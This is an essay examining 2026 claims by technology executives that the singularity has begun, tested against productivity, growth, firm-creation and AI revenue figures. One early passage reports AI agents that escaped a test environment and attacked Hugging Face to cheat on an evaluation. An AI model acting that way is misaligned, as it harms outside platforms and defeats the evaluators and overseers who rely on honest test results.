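Data center construction already shows that one kind of growth can crowd out another. According to Rainey, American home building shrank at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 as investment in data centers displaced it, and imports of AI-related goods such as chips held back growth.

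### Who said it had begun

Several technology executives declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun. Each of them would profit if customers and investors believed this, so the evidence they give is a better guide than how confident they sound.

Musk said in January 2026 that the singularity had begun, and said so again in July in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. One of these was an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. He seems to have meant little more than that AI had become astonishingly capable. His economic forecast is easier to test. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* mentions his speculation that triple-digit annual growth could start in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which would mean the economy at least doubled every year.

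In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), technology analyst Brian Jackson said the Hugging Face attack did not prove that the singularity had begun, because people had set the task and OpenAI could still shut the agents down. He thinks a singularity requires AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Good's argument is less strict, since it allows for machines that design better machines entirely on their owners' orders.

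Altman said in the same month, "We are now, like, in the singularity." His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" had described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, any new ability can then count as a further sign of the singularity. Because such a singularity would feel normal to the people living through it, the claim that it has begun is very hard to disprove.

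Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but they had the best economic evidence. Kahn reports these figures from Stripe:

- The number of companies incorporated through its Atlas service more than doubled.
- New sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, its largest jump ever.
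- The median new customer of 2026 had 50 percent more revenue than the median new customer of 2025 at the same stage.

Some of this could be Stripe winning business from its competitors. National data show a similar but smaller change. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed Census Bureau figures and found that the creation of one-person firms had risen 20 percent since 2025, while the creation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

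Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case in an October lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) uses "singularity" to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He noted that research productivity has fallen for half a century and argued that AI can reverse this. Besides the year's results in mathematics, he cited viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, drugs largely designed by AI that were in clinical trials, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark acknowledges that he is both describing these events and helping to cause them.

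Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

### The claims against the three meanings

Nearly all of these claims fit the core claim of accelerating change, the most modest of the three meanings. Clark's version has good support in mathematics and software, but his claim that all of science will speed up is a forecast. In biology, his examples show that AI can produce drug candidates quickly, but a drug still needs years of trials, and he does not show that useful treatments are arriving faster.

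The evidence for an intelligence explosion is weaker. AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, but the evidence does not yet show that the pace keeps rising, and Google found no significant speed-up.

The horizon meaning, in which older ways of forecasting fail, fits worst, because economic forecasters are making much the same kinds of predictions as before. In late November, for example, *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cited an estimate that American growth would slow from 4.3 percent to 2.9 percent in the next quarter. Clark also gave his audience a fairly detailed account of what to expect, after quoting Vinge's line about discarding our models.

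### The claims against the economic data

American output grew at a 4.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Investment in AI and software contributed to this growth. But building a data center counts as output whether or not the AI inside it is useful, so a construction boom is weak evidence that machines are transforming the economy.

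Productivity is a better measure. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the same quarter, the fastest since 2020, but figures for single quarters are unreliable, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent. Hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation, far less than the rapid wage growth in Nordhaus's simulation.

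The figures for corporations outside finance are much more favorable to the Collisons and Clark. Output per hour rose 5.0 percent over the year, and profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. If such growth lasts for several years, it will be a break with the past, but these estimates are preliminary and cover only part of the economy.

Employment hasn't changed abruptly either. Unemployment is still low, and total hours worked, including those of the self-employed, rose just 0.2 percent over the year. The surge in one-person firms therefore doesn't seem to have added much work overall. Some of the new owners may be doing the same work they used to do for an employer. Their revenue also overstates what they add to the economy, since part of it goes to the AI companies whose tools they use.

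These figures rule out the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They don't rule out Clark's claim about science, because a result like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to measured output. Economic statistics would also give very little warning of a fast transition. In Hanson's example, the economy moves to doubling every 2.3 weeks. In the first year that anyone could notice the change, growth is only 6 percent higher than before, so a rate of 3 percent becomes about 3.2 percent. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The government's latest revision to a single quarter's growth was 0.9 percentage points, several times the size of that first increase.

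### Whether organizations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another explanation of why such capable AI has changed economic totals so little. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

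The history of electrification supports their view. Factories had electric motors for decades before owners rearranged the machinery to make good use of them. Similarly, far more employees in the Gallup surveys thought AI had helped them than were sure it had transformed their workplace.

But unlike an electric motor, AI can help reorganize the company that adopts it. It can rewrite old software, train staff and draft new procedures, so better AI may also shorten the time adoption takes. A system that can do a whole job also requires less reorganization than one that does a tenth of it, because a manager can treat it like a new employee. And even if existing companies don't change, new ones that use AI can replace them. Stripe's figures support this last point, at least for businesses that one person can start with a laptop, but they provide little evidence about hospitals, power grids or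 anything else that requires a license or a building.

AI companies' revenue is probably the best measure of how fast customers are adopting their products. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He warned that the acceleration might only reflect Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Later data fit that explanation, as Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Fortune, November 2026).

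Even the slower rate is about 4.7-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion for the quarter equals only about 0.2 percent of American output, which helps explain why adoption this fast barely shows up in the national figures. If it kept growing at that slower rate, though, its revenue would equal the country's present output in about four years, so either its growth must slow sharply or the economy must become very different.
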